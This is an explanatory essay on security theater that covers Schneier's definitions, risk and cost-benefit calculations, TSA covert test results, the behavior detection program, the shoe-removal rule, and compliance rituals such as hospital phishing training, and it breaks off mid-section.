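# Security theater: measures that reassure without protecting

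## What security theater means

Security theater is security that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, coined the term in *Beyond Fear* (2003), a book on how to judge security measures, and writers soon applied it to the airport rules that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the passage that introduced the term, quoted in Barry Popik's entry *Security Theater*, Schneier wrote that security is partly a state of mind, so a countermeasure (any step to reduce a risk from an attacker, whether or not it works) should give people the feeling of security as well as the reality. He said some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and called these "palliative at best".

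Security in this sense means protection against intentional harm. Schneier uses "safety" for protection against accidents. The difference affects how a defense fails, because a burglar looks for a weak window, while a storm hits all the windows alike.

### Feeling and reality

Schneier argued in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) that the reality of security is a matter of calculation, based on how probable various harms are and how well countermeasures reduce them. The feeling of security depends on how people react to both. In *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, Schneier blames some of the confusion on English using the word "security" for both the feeling and the reality. Each can be high or low regardless of the other, so there are four combinations. Similarly, actual risk is the chance of a harm, and perceived risk is what people believe that chance to be.

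| | People feel safe | People feel unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk is low | A customer draws cash inside a staffed bank at noon and thinks nothing of it. | A mother worries each time a doctor takes her newborn away for a test. |
| Actual risk is high | A cyclist leaves an expensive bicycle at a busy station on a thin cable that a thief can cut in seconds. | The cyclist leaves the bicycle there with no lock at all, at the spot where thieves took her last one. |

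Schneier's own example is the worried mother. He counted about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years. With about 4 million births a year, the chance of abduction was roughly 1 in 375,000, while about 1 American infant in 145 died of any cause. Hospitals still fit newborns with ankle bracelets that set off an alarm at the ward door, and he thought they did so mainly to reassure the mothers.

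Security theater makes people feel safer without changing how safe they are. If they were already safe, it corrects a mistaken fear, which is why Schneier later defended some of it. But it gives people who are at risk false confidence, so a cyclist who trusts a weak cable lock stops shopping for a better one.

People's sense of security tends to match their actual security again once they notice a gap between the two. Schneier says this requires enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion from, and not too much emotion clouding the matter. Burglar alarms meet both conditions, because burglaries are common and anyone can look at the crime figures. A national antiterrorism system meets neither. If no attack came in the years before it and none in the years after, the record is the same whether the system works or not. One would expect security theater to last longest where attacks are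 rare and frightening.

### Effect and purpose

Two definitions of the term are in use, and Schneier has used both. The first is based on effect. *America's Flimsy Fortress* (2004) describes theater as ways of making people feel safer "without actually improving anything", and *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) uses nearly the same wording. The second is based on purpose. The 2007 essay defines theater as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". An older Wikipedia definition that Popik reproduces requires both. A measure can meet one definition without meeting the other, as the hospital bracelet shows. Schneier called it theater because of what he took to be its purpose, yet an alarm does sound if someone carries the baby through the door.

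The photo ID check in office lobbies is theater if the term is defined by effect, but may not be if it is defined by purpose. Schneier complains that nobody has ever explained what protection it gives. A guard who looks at a driver's license learns that the visitor owns a card with his own face on it, but not whether he has business in the building or what he means to do there. Most people who mean harm own a license like everyone else. PRI (2008), the American public radio network, pointed out when introducing an interview with Schneier that the September 11 hijackers carried genuine ones. The check is more useful if the guard also compares the name with a list of expected visitors. A building manager who requires only the ID may still sincerely believe that criminals will not risk showing their faces. He has then hired the guard to stop criminals, so the check is not theater by the purpose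 definition.

On September 27, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay state governors to post the National Guard, the states' part-time military force, at airport checkpoints. In his *Remarks to Airline Employees in Chicago, Illinois* (2001), he promised "visible security measures" so that travelers would know the government was serious. He also said the troops would improve security right away, so the deployment was meant both to reassure and to protect. Officials closer to the deployment talked mostly about reassuring the public. The governor of California, Gray Davis, said the troops would give the public peace of mind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Posted at LAX, S.F. Airport* (2001). A Guard general in Minnesota wanted to "reassure our public that our skies are safe", the Minnesota Daily reported. John Reppert, a retired Army general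 at Harvard, said in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A., S.F. Airports to Get National Guard* that, in his opinion, the troops were there to restore confidence.

It is harder to determine how the soldiers affected actual risk. Schneier bases much of his case on their guns having no bullets, and adds that they lacked the training to improve the checkpoints or even to serve as a useful pair of eyes. A Guard captain in Los Angeles, however, called them "an extra set of eyes and ears" and said her troops kept the magazines out of their rifles as a common safety precaution, on orders from the federal aviation regulator.

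Some National Guard soldiers at airports did carry loaded weapons. Leila Fujimori, in *National Guard tight-lipped on whether guns had ammo in isle airports* (2002), reported that a New York spokesman confirmed the rifles there were unloaded, and that Pennsylvania guardsmen described a ban on loaded weapons at 16 airports. But when the *Philadelphia Inquirer* asked 19 other states, twelve said their soldiers carried loaded weapons and seven declined to comment. Hawaii's Guard refused to say because terrorists would like to know. An attacker who cannot tell a loaded rifle from an empty one may avoid both, so the deployment may have reduced the risk somewhat even though its purpose was largely theater. Neither Schneier nor the Guard offered a measurement of this effect.

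Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to reduce the risk its sponsors say it addresses. This definition is based on effect, which is easier to judge than motive because motives are often mixed and outsiders can rarely inspect them.

### Error, fraud and partial protection

A security measure is an honest error when the people in charge believe it works and are wrong. If it also reassures the public, it is theater by effect, whatever anyone intended. Officials' response to evidence that a measure doesn't work usually shows whether the error was honest. In July 2007, according to an Associated Press report that Popik excerpts, US authorities had concluded that a ban on cigarette lighters in aircraft did little to make flying safer, and they were about to allow most kinds back on board. Kip Hawley, who ran the Transportation Security Administration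 (the agency that screens American air passengers), called taking lighters away "security theater".

Security theater, unlike fraud, doesn't require a lie. It can be open, as it was when Governor Davis told reporters that the soldiers were there for peace of mind. Fraud also doesn't have to reassure anyone, since someone who sells a burglar alarm he knows is useless commits fraud even if the buyer feels no safer.

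Partial protection is what people most often mistake for theater. A lock that stops only half the burglars who try it is still worth having. Schneier titled one chapter of *Beyond Fear* "All Countermeasures Have Some Value, But No Countermeasure Is Perfect", and in the 2004 essay where he complains of "far too much" theater, he also grants that airport screening "isn't completely ineffective". The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart go further in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), writing that even a single guard at one building's entrance adds safety, "however microscopically". If that is right, hardly any measure does nothing, and calling something theater means claiming that its effect is very small.

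### The net benefit of a measure

The usual way to put a number on it, which both Nieman Watchdog and Slate have set out for general readers, is to multiply three quantities and compare the product with the cost:

net benefit = p·L·e − C

Here p is the yearly probability of a successful attack without the measure, and L is the loss from such an attack. The variable e is the share of the risk that the measure removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and C is the measure's yearly cost, including delay and inconvenience where they can be priced.

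It matters that risk is calculated by multiplying likelihood, vulnerability and consequences rather than adding them. Mueller and Stewart describe how the US Department of Homeland Security often gave a possible target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences that nobody will ever attack scores 80, while one with 50 points that somebody is certain to attack scores only 70. Multiplying gives the first target a risk of zero.

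Suppose an office building has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious break-in each year, and a break-in would cost the tenants $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The owner could hire a lobby guard to look at photo IDs for $60,000 a year. Tenants would see the guard every morning, but if the guard stopped 1 percent of intruders, the annual benefit would be $1,000, for a net loss of $59,000. The owner could instead put proper locks on the stairwell doors for $15,000 a year. Tenants might never notice them, but if the locks stopped 40 percent of intrusions, the annual benefit would be $40,000, for a net gain of $25,000.

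Often nobody knows e, but the owner can still calculate the value at which the measure would just pay for itself, which is C divided by p·L. For the guard, that is 60,000/100,000, or 0.6. The owner can see that a glance at a driver's license will not stop 60 percent of break-ins, even if he doesn't know whether the true figure is 0.01 or 0.03.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on whether the soldiers were worth the money. California's deployment took about 800 troops and cost the state about $40 million over eight months, as Paul Glader reported in *National Guard troops leave California airports after months on duty* (2002). To justify that cost, the troops would have had to lower the probability of an attack during those months by 4 percentage points if the attack would do $1 billion of damage, or by 0.4 points if it would do $10 billion. The formula does not count any value in making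 passengers feel safer.

A measure whose costs exceed its benefits is not necessarily theater. One that removes 90 percent of a risk at ten times the sensible price is expensive protection. Theater, which can be cheap, lowers perceived risk while removing almost none of the actual risk.

The value of e also depends on which measures are already in place. A measure's marginal effect is the reduction in risk it adds to that of the existing measures. Once the owner has fitted the stairwell locks, the expected loss is down to $60,000, and the ID guard would have to stop every remaining break-in just to cover his wages. Similarly, a stairwell alarm that would stop 40 percent of intrusions on its own has no marginal effect if the locks already stop those same intrusions.

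### Threat models, movie plots and covert tests

These numbers are meaningless without a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what the defender is protecting. The guard who checks IDs may deter an impulsive thief who doesn't want to show his name, but he won't stop an employee or a planner with a valid license. Schneier thinks that working hard against outsiders while ignoring insiders may be the most common mistake in security. Similarly, tamper-resistant seals on medicine bottles may expose a clumsy tamperer, but Schneier points out that a poisoner with a syringe can go straight through the seal.

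A threat model can also be too narrow. Schneier calls the result a movie-plot threat, "an overly specific attack scenario" such as terrorists with crop dusters or a poisoned milk supply. Some of these plots have happened, which makes them more vivid. Airports screened shoes because one man had hidden a bomb in his, and police in other cities searched subway passengers after bombers struck the London Underground. Schneier argued in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) that such a defense works only if the defender guesses the next plot correctly.

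Suppose subways account for a tenth of the total risk from bombs in public places. In the notation above, a perfect subway defense then has an e of at most 0.1. If every bomber it turns away boards a bus instead and does the same damage there, e falls to zero, even though subway riders are safer. Security specialists call this switch of target, method or time displacement. Displacement can be partial. Schneier acknowledges that some targets attract terrorists more than others, such as airplanes, where a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. An attacker who has to settle for a second choice may do less harm, and e should then include that reduction.

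When attacks are rare, e is hard to observe, so defenders stage their own attacks. In a covert test, undercover testers try to get past staff who do not know they are being tested, as government testers do at American airport checkpoints. Schneier calls testing one of the hardest things in security, both impossible and essential. He writes in *Beyond Fear* that a test may not show that a defense will work, but where people are involved it shows a good deal about how the defense might fail. A covert test also captures only part of e, because it measures how often staff catch someone who has already decided to try and leaves out attackers who stayed away because of the checkpoint or went somewhere else.

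## Airport screening and what its tests found

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers at about 440 American airports. Since 2004, auditors from its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, have run covert tests in which they try to get past its security. John Roth, then the department's inspector general and in charge of those auditors, counted eight rounds of tests in *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016). The results are the main evidence in the argument over whether the checkpoint is theater.

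### What each layer should catch

Before passengers reach the airport, TSA compares their names with government lists and assigns each person one of three levels of screening, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. People who match a list of known or suspected terrorists get enhanced screening. People whom TSA considers low risk, such as members of its PreCheck program, get lighter, expedited screening, and everyone else gets standard screening. The lists can only catch people whom the intelligence agencies already know about. In his testimony *TSA*, Roth (2015) told a House committee that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to those agencies, and that their recruiters had picked many of them for that reason.

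At the checkpoint, an officer confirms that the passenger's photo ID and boarding pass are genuine, belong to the passenger and match. This check does more than the one in the office lobby because the passenger's name is also checked against a watch list. It should stop a listed terrorist from flying under someone else's name, but it has no effect on an unlisted attacker who flies under his own name.

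The passenger then walks through a metal detector or an imaging scanner. A metal detector should catch guns and knives. It won't detect a bomb with no metal in it, and a passenger carried a non-metallic device onto an aircraft on Christmas Day 2009. Imaging scanners can detect some of these bombs because they pick out objects and anomalies under clothing. Meanwhile the carry-on bag goes through an X-ray machine, and an officer has to interpret the image.

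An alarm from any of these machines shows only that something may be there, so an officer has to investigate. The officer may pat the passenger down, swab for explosive particles or run a chemical test on a powder. Passengers on the enhanced level get a pat-down and a search of their belongings even if no machine alarms. TSA also selects some people at random for extra checks, which may catch an attacker whom no list or machine would flag. Checked bags go through separate machines that measure the physical characteristics of the contents and alarm when these resemble those of explosives.

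TSA often describes this arrangement as multiple layers of security, and layers do help if they fail independently. If two unrelated layers each miss half of all weapons, only a quarter get past both. But a weapon in a bag doesn't go through the body scanner, so most of the layers are irrelevant to any one attempt. Within a layer, every step must succeed for the weapon to be found. If a scanner alarms on 80 percent of hidden weapons and the officer who follows up finds 60 percent of those, the layer catches 48 percent (0.8 × 0.6), which is worse than either step alone.

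### The covert tests of 2015 and 2017

In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (June 2015), Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News that TSA had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. Their sources were officials briefed on the results, which the government classifies as secret. In one test, an undercover tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then patted him down missed the fake explosive he was carrying.

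Roth told a Senate hearing that the 2015 testers were auditors from his own staff, without "any specialized background or training in this kind of work." ABC had called them "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system. It also recalled that John Pistole, a former head of TSA, had described such testers in 2013 as "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures and could hide things better than any real terrorist. If that description fitted the 2015 testers, the results would be weak evidence of how screening performs against ordinary attackers. Homeland Security officials implied this when they played down the failures, according to The Washington Times (2015), but Roth's testimony contradicted them.

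The auditors ran tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. Roth told the House committee that the results were consistent across all of them. He said the tests covered the whole checkpoint under real-world conditions. The failures, he said, involved technology, TSA's procedures and human error, and some layers of security were "simply missing".

Roth's point about consistency is weaker than it sounds because each airport had so few tests, about nine if the seventy were spread evenly over the eight airports. With nine tests, an airport that caught testers at twice the average rate would still have caught none of them nearly half the time. The tests show that failure was widespread, but not that all eight airports were equally bad or that private screeners did no better than federal ones.

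The overall rate is also uncertain. Three detections in 70 trials is 4.3 percent, but a somewhat better or worse checkpoint could have produced the same count by luck. If the true detection rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly k detections is

P(k) = C(70, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(70 − k)

where C(70, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 70 trials end in detection. The upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval is the rate at which three or fewer detections would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Adding the terms for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 12 percent. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more detections would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 0.9 percent. The 2015 result therefore fits a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 1 to 12 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, since testers who repeat a method at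 the same airport may meet the same weakness again, and that would make the interval wider. Even so, nobody can explain the result by saying that a good checkpoint had an unlucky month.

The rate applies to the weapons and methods the auditors chose, so it is not the same as e. A real bomber has to build a working device and has more reason to look nervous than an auditor, who loses nothing if an officer stops him. The tests also don't measure any deterrent effect, such as the one metal detectors may have had on hijackers.

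Roth's office had found problems in earlier tests. In *TSA*, he described a 2014 test of checked-baggage screening that found no improvement since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it in between. In the notation used earlier, C rose while e stayed about the same. In 2012, auditors who tested access to the secure areas of airports found ways for people without clearance to reach aircraft and baggage unaccompanied, which would let an attacker bypass the checkpoint.

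According to Defense Daily, Roth told a House subcommittee that the 2015 results had not surprised his office or TSA, because TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results. Within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary findings, Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson called in TSA's leaders and told them to produce a plan. The department later changed TSA's leadership, training and procedures.

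The auditors tested airport screening again two years later. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported for ABC that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When they asked a source familiar with the classified report whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." The source also said the results were better than in 2015.

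If the failure rate was 80 percent, detection had risen from about 4 percent to about 20. Over another 70 trials, that would mean 14 detections instead of 3, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. But neither the number of trials nor any comparison of the two sets of methods is public, and easier tests would also have raised the detection rate. The auditors made eight recommendations, which TSA accepted, and members of Congress pressed the agency to install scanners that show bags in three dimensions. Installation has been slow. In May 2025, MeriTalk's *TSA Budget Cut Sparks Security, Privatization Concerns* reported that TSA had said every checkpoint would have them by 2043.

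### How TSA tested itself

Inspectors general test airport screening once every few years. For more regular information, TSA relied on its own staff, who ran thousands of covert tests at the airports where they worked. When a contractor repeated some of those tests in 2015, screeners did worse than they had in the staff's tests.

In *How Not to Red Team*, Micah Zenko, a specialist in this kind of testing, goes through GAO's 2016 review of the episode. TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates at the 40 airports concerned had probably overstated how well screeners performed. The main suspicion was that screeners could tell who the testers were. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding anonymous people to play passengers. One airport used state and local government employees and customs staff. A smaller one used new hires, the National Guard and the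 FBI, because screeners would recognize anyone from the local TSA office. Zenko adds that testers who know and like the screeners may warn them or unintentionally give themselves away.

A screener who recognizes the tester searches that bag carefully, passes, and goes back to his normal habits with the next passenger. The test then measures how well he can search when he knows there is something to find. The result is useful, but it doesn't measure how likely he is to stop a stranger.

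TSA rebuilt its testing in 2016, and GAO's 2019 review describes two programs. The first belonged to an office called Inspection, which looks for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including equipment and procedures. Inspection hired statisticians and engineers and began choosing airports at random. It told the local security director about each test only just before the test started. Its testers tried several checkpoints at once and then left the airport, because word spreads once staff at one checkpoint know. For a single scenario in fiscal year 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports, four times the inspector general's 70, which halves the random error for the same detection rate. GAO judged the program's results sound.

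The second program, under an office called Security Operations, tested whether screeners followed procedure. Airport staff still ran most of the tests, but teams from headquarters now repeated some of them as a check. If the airport teams' tests were truly covert, both should have found similar detection rates. GAO compared them using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The checked baggage results were close enough to meet TSA's own standard, but the checkpoint results were not. With 12,000 tests the random error is below one percentage point, but that precision doesn't help if the screeners know who is testing them, and 70 tests by strangers can be more informative.

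GAO also criticized what Security Operations chose to test. TSA's own risk assessment for 2016 included 20 attack scenarios that went through PreCheck lanes, where screening is lighter. The following year, one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used involved a PreCheck lane. Its officials said they relied mainly on professional judgment about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. That is a sensible way to find poorly done pat-downs, but it doesn't prioritize the weakest lanes, which an attacker would look for first.

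Even the good tests led to few repairs. Inspection had sent nine weaknesses to a new agency-wide process for fixing them since 2015, but by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should begin. Zenko had reported the same problem at the local level, where headquarters neither required airports to act on the findings nor tracked whether they did. At a hearing in June 2019, a GAO official said five of the nine recommendations in GAO's review were still open and called the ability of TSA's tests to provide good information "not so good", according to Bloomberg News' *Democrats Grill TSA on Security as Resources Shifted to Border* (2019). Covert tests reduce risk only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find, but the agency can report the number of tests to Congress either way.

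### Behavior detection and the price of a layer

TSA also trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The program, called Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques, employed more than 2,800 people and cost about $878 million from fiscal year 2007 through 2012, according to Roth's *TSA*.

The idea had precedents. In 1999 a customs officer in Washington State thought Ahmed Ressam was acting oddly and had his car searched, which turned up explosives meant for Los Angeles International Airport. In 2001 an immigration officer refused entry to Mohammed al Qahtani, the intended twentieth hijacker of September 11, because his answers were evasive. Both were border officers dealing with one traveler at a time, whereas the airport program asked its staff to pick people out of a crowd.

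Two reviews in 2013 found little to support TSA's behavior detection program. Roth's office concluded that TSA could not show that officers judged passengers objectively or that the program was worth its cost, and it found faults in how the agency selected and trained them. GAO questioned the behavioral indicators themselves rather than how officers applied them. It analyzed more than 400 studies and concluded that the indicators might not be effective in identifying people who pose a risk.

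The number of innocent passengers makes the task harder still. TSA was screening about 1.8 million people a day, or 657 million a year. Suppose one passenger a year is an attacker, and that officers have a 50 percent chance of noticing him while wrongly flagging only 1 innocent passenger in 1,000. Both rates are invented, and both favor the program. Officers would then stop about 657,000 innocent people a year, and the chance that any given flagged passenger was the attacker would be about 1 in 1.3 million. The program could still be useful, since a second search takes little time. But TSA could also search 1 passenger in 1,000 at random and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the attacker. The officers add value only to the extent that they do better than random selection, and they won't if the indicators carry no information.

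The break-even formula, e = C/(p·L), gives the share of the remaining risk that the program had to remove to pay for itself. Spread over six fiscal years, $878 million is about $146 million a year. If an attack would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year with every other layer in place, the expected annual loss is $1 billion, and behavior detection has to remove 14.6 percent of the risk. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 50, it has to remove 73 percent. If the chance is 1 in 10 but the attack would cost $1 billion, it has to remove 146 percent, which is impossible. GAO's doubts about the indicators make it hard to believe that the program achieved even the 14.6 percent reduction.

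Mueller and Stewart also applied cost-benefit analysis to defenses aboard the aircraft and judged hardened cockpit doors good value and air marshals poor value. A hardened door protects every flight the plane makes, and it keeps a hijacker away from the controls even if the checkpoint missed his knife. A marshal protects only the flight he is on, and he adds less once the door is locked. Neither does much about a hidden bomb, so the case for passenger screening rests mostly on detecting explosives, and mock explosives were among the items auditors repeatedly got past screeners.

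### Liquids

The limit on liquids in carry-on bags followed a 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. Roth cites the plot as one that intelligence foiled and screening could not have detected. The limit gets around that weakness in screening because an officer who can't tell a dangerous liquid from a harmless one can still see that a bottle is too big.

The limit on bottle size has a clearer purpose than many travelers assume, though it has the weakness of any defense built around a known plot. The three-dimensional scanners that TSA is installing let officers examine a bag's contents more effectively, and the more officers can learn from the image, the less the limit adds. The limit remained in place when TSA relaxed its rule on shoes in July 2025.

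### The shoe rule

Three months after the September 11 attacks, Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on an American Airlines flight to Miami. French police had questioned him briefly and let him board. Passengers and crew stopped him, and the plane landed safely in Boston. In 2006, the TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes, citing "a continuing threat", according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*.

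The shoe rule became one of the best-known examples of security theater. It was visible and inconvenient, and it seemed to guard against one man's plan after he had already failed. It also had a large exception, because from 2013 PreCheck members, who now pay about $78 for five years, could keep their shoes on. Exempting them is defensible if TSA has checked that they are low risk. But Roth told the House committee that TSA had also sent randomly chosen members of the public through PreCheck without assessing their risk, and that the extra security meant to make up for this was often absent. An attacker at the time therefore had some chance of keeping his shoes on without applying for PreCheck.

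Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the shoes-off rule on July 8, 2025. She said that screening technology had changed and that the government now used several layers of security. She also wanted shorter lines before the soccer World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. The department promised greater "hospitality for travelers" and said standards would not fall. Noem was "fully confident" that the newer screening would keep travelers safe, according to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

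The department's inspector general, by then Joseph Cuffari, sent undercover testers to find out. His audit is classified, so the public knows of it only through press accounts and letters from officials and members of Congress. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reported that, according to the audit, TSA's scanners cannot screen shoes effectively. The Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*, was narrower. People familiar with the audit told the Journal that some full-body scanners can't scan shoes, and that the policy change had inadvertently created a new vulnerability. Whether all scanners or only some have this flaw matters to an attacker only if he can tell which scanner he will face.

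CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on letters received by House Homeland Security Committee staff, reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people: three members of Congress, two employees of the inspector general, seven people from the department and one from the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders were not on the list. Cuffari wrote that he had been unable to discuss the substance of the audit with TSA since September 18, 2025, when Noem issued the memorandum restricting it. He asked for the restriction to end and got no answer.

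Cuffari issued the final report on November 1, 2025, and the department missed its 90-day deadline to say whether it agreed and what it would do. Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations. On March 4, 2026, Cuffari wrote to TSA that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. The department had by then gone about four months without responding to him, whereas in 2015 Johnson took a day to call in TSA's leaders.

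Keeping such a finding secret can be justified because an attacker could use it to find weaknesses, but anyone standing in line can see that passengers keep their shoes on. Withholding the audit from TSA's leaders kept it from the people who could have changed the scanners, the procedures or the rule.

On April 3, 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that TSA bring back the shoe rule immediately. She called ending it a "reckless act", according to a CBS report carried by WTOP. Duckworth said the inspector general had considered the problem urgent enough to send Noem a rare "Seven-Day Letter", and that the department's failure to respond broke federal law. By then Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem at the department.

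Mullin kept the TSA policy of letting passengers leave their shoes on, which was still in force 16 months after the shoe-removal rule ended. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'* (Price, 2026) reported on November 18, 2026, that he had defended the policy at a House hearing, telling Representative Eli Crane that the change had never put anyone at risk. Attacks are so rare that the absence of one in those 16 months is weak evidence for Mullin's view.

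The quarrel between Noem and the auditors concerns one part of the rule's value. The share of risk that the rule removed by catching bombs can be written as

e = s · d · (1 − r)

Here s is the share of the total risk that comes from bombs in shoes, d is how much taking shoes off raises the chance of catching one, and r is the share of the averted harm that returns through displacement. Noem's position implies that d had fallen to almost zero because the new scanners detected bombs in shoes that passengers were still wearing. The auditors reportedly found that the scanners did not. In that case, d is roughly the chance that an officer spots the bomb when the shoes are X-rayed, and the covert tests of 2015 and 2017 give no reason to think that chance is high.

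Suppose a tenth of the risk comes from shoes, removing them raises detection by 30 percentage points, and half the averted harm comes back in some other form. Then e is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent. With an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the rule saves $15 million. If 657 million passengers a year each spend 20 seconds on their shoes, they lose 3.65 million hours, worth $73 million at $20 an hour. That leaves out people who drove instead because they found the screening tiresome. On these invented but plausible numbers, the rule cost almost five times what it was worth, though ending it still made flying slightly more dangerous.

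The critics who called the rule theater and the auditors who say that ending it opened a gap can both be right, because removing even a very small protection can create a real vulnerability. The department could have defended the change by saying that the rule added too little safety to justify the time it took, but it said instead that its technology had made the rule unnecessary. If the press accounts of the audit are accurate, that assurance made passengers feel safer than they were.

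## How security rules turn into compliance rituals

Hospitals, banks and software companies have to account for their security to outsiders, as the TSA does. Their regulators, insurers and customers can't watch the staff at work, so they ask for evidence that the organization follows certain rules. Producing that evidence can gradually replace the security work it is supposed to document.

### One control from start to finish

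UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, requires every employee to take a security course once a year. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) examined what the course achieved. Their study lets us trace one control (the compliance term for a countermeasure) from the original risk to the final record.

The risk is that outsiders get into the hospital's systems and steal patient records, or lock the files and demand a ransom. American health organizations had more than 725 large data breaches in 2023. One common way in is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM study in which phishing was the largest single source of breaches, at 16 percent. Phishing is therefore a sensible priority for a hospital, but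 naming it as the risk leaves out the sources of the other 84 percent of breaches.

Next, the organization chooses a control. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large health organizations train staff in security awareness every year and send them simulated phishing emails every month. An organization that chooses training treats phishing as a problem of what employees know, and it tends to stop asking whether something else would protect them better. Ho and colleagues think the money would probably be better spent on hardware login keys, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

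An auditor can check when an employee last completed security training, but not how the employee will handle next month's email. The hospital's personnel system assigns the course, records when the employee finishes it and assigns it again 365 days later. In practice, the requirement is now to have finished the course within the past year. Earlier studies found that people's gains on security quizzes disappear within one to five months of training, so an employee can remain compliant for months after any benefit has gone.

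Employees then produce the evidence by watching videos and answering short quizzes. On average, 83.7 percent of them were up to date on their training when a simulated phishing email arrived. An employee who kept clicking until he could finish the course counts as up to date, the same as one who thought about every question.

A hospital can tell an insurer or a regulator that it trains its staff against phishing, and they will probably assume that the staff are harder to fool. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this at UC San Diego Health. For every additional 30 days since an employee had finished the course, the odds of clicking on a simulated phishing email changed by a factor of 0.998 (95 percent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). If the course helped at first and then wore off, the factor would be above 1. Employees who were overdue for the course clicked about as often as those who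 had finished it within the past month. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that never fades is still possible. But that would be surprising, given how quickly quiz scores fell in the earlier studies.

### Decoupling and the audit society

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, not because the structures improve the work. They called these expectations myths, meaning shared beliefs, true or not, about how a proper organization runs. An organization that conforms gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival.

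A rule written for every organization rarely suits the daily work of any one of them. An organization that dropped the rule would lose legitimacy, and one that followed it to the letter would disrupt its work. Organizations therefore keep the rule on paper and let people work as before. This gap between formal rules and what members do is called decoupling. Because close inspection would expose the gap, these organizations also reduce internal coordination and control, according to *Institutionalized Organizations*. A nurse may well be right to click through a security video to get back to a patient, but she is decoupling on a small scale.

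Other organizations then copy the rule. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the research that followed, describes how such myths become more entrenched as more organizations conform to them. A hospital without phishing training would now have to explain why, and its lawyers would worry about liability after a breach.

Decoupling explains only part of what happened at UC San Diego Health. More than four in five employees had taken the course on time, so the rule and their conduct mostly matched. The larger gap was between taking the course and avoiding the emails. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offered an explanation that fits this gap better. He described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, technology and teaching audits joined financial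 ones, and traced it to political demands for accountability and control.

Power argued that auditing changes the organizations it examines. An auditor who can't directly judge surgery or teaching instead checks whether the organization has a system for controlling quality, and whether that system leaves records. Managers respond by building systems that leave good records, and work that shows up in those records gets more attention than work that doesn't. Under decoupling, the paperwork at least doesn't interfere with the real work. Power also worried that paperwork could displace the real work, as when a security team puts off repairing its servers because it is spending weeks collecting screenshots for an auditor.

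Power's evidence was weaker than his argument. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) revisited three criticisms of his book: that it centered on Britain, that it gave no mechanism by which the effects persist, and that it "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning it chose cases because they showed the effect. Cases chosen that way can't reveal how common the effect is. He had already tried to supply the mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), with a model built around the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor check what people did. He concluded that auditing does not inherently undermine an organization's values and may add to them. Determining whether a particular check has become a ritual therefore requires looking at its results.

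### What phishing training achieves

Simulated phishing emails measure results more directly than completion dates do. Many organizations show a training page to any employee who clicks on one, a practice known as embedded training. UC San Diego Health tested it in 2023 over eight monthly campaigns, with 19,789 employees randomly divided into five roughly equal groups. After a click, four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or tailored to the email that had fooled them. The control group saw only an error message.

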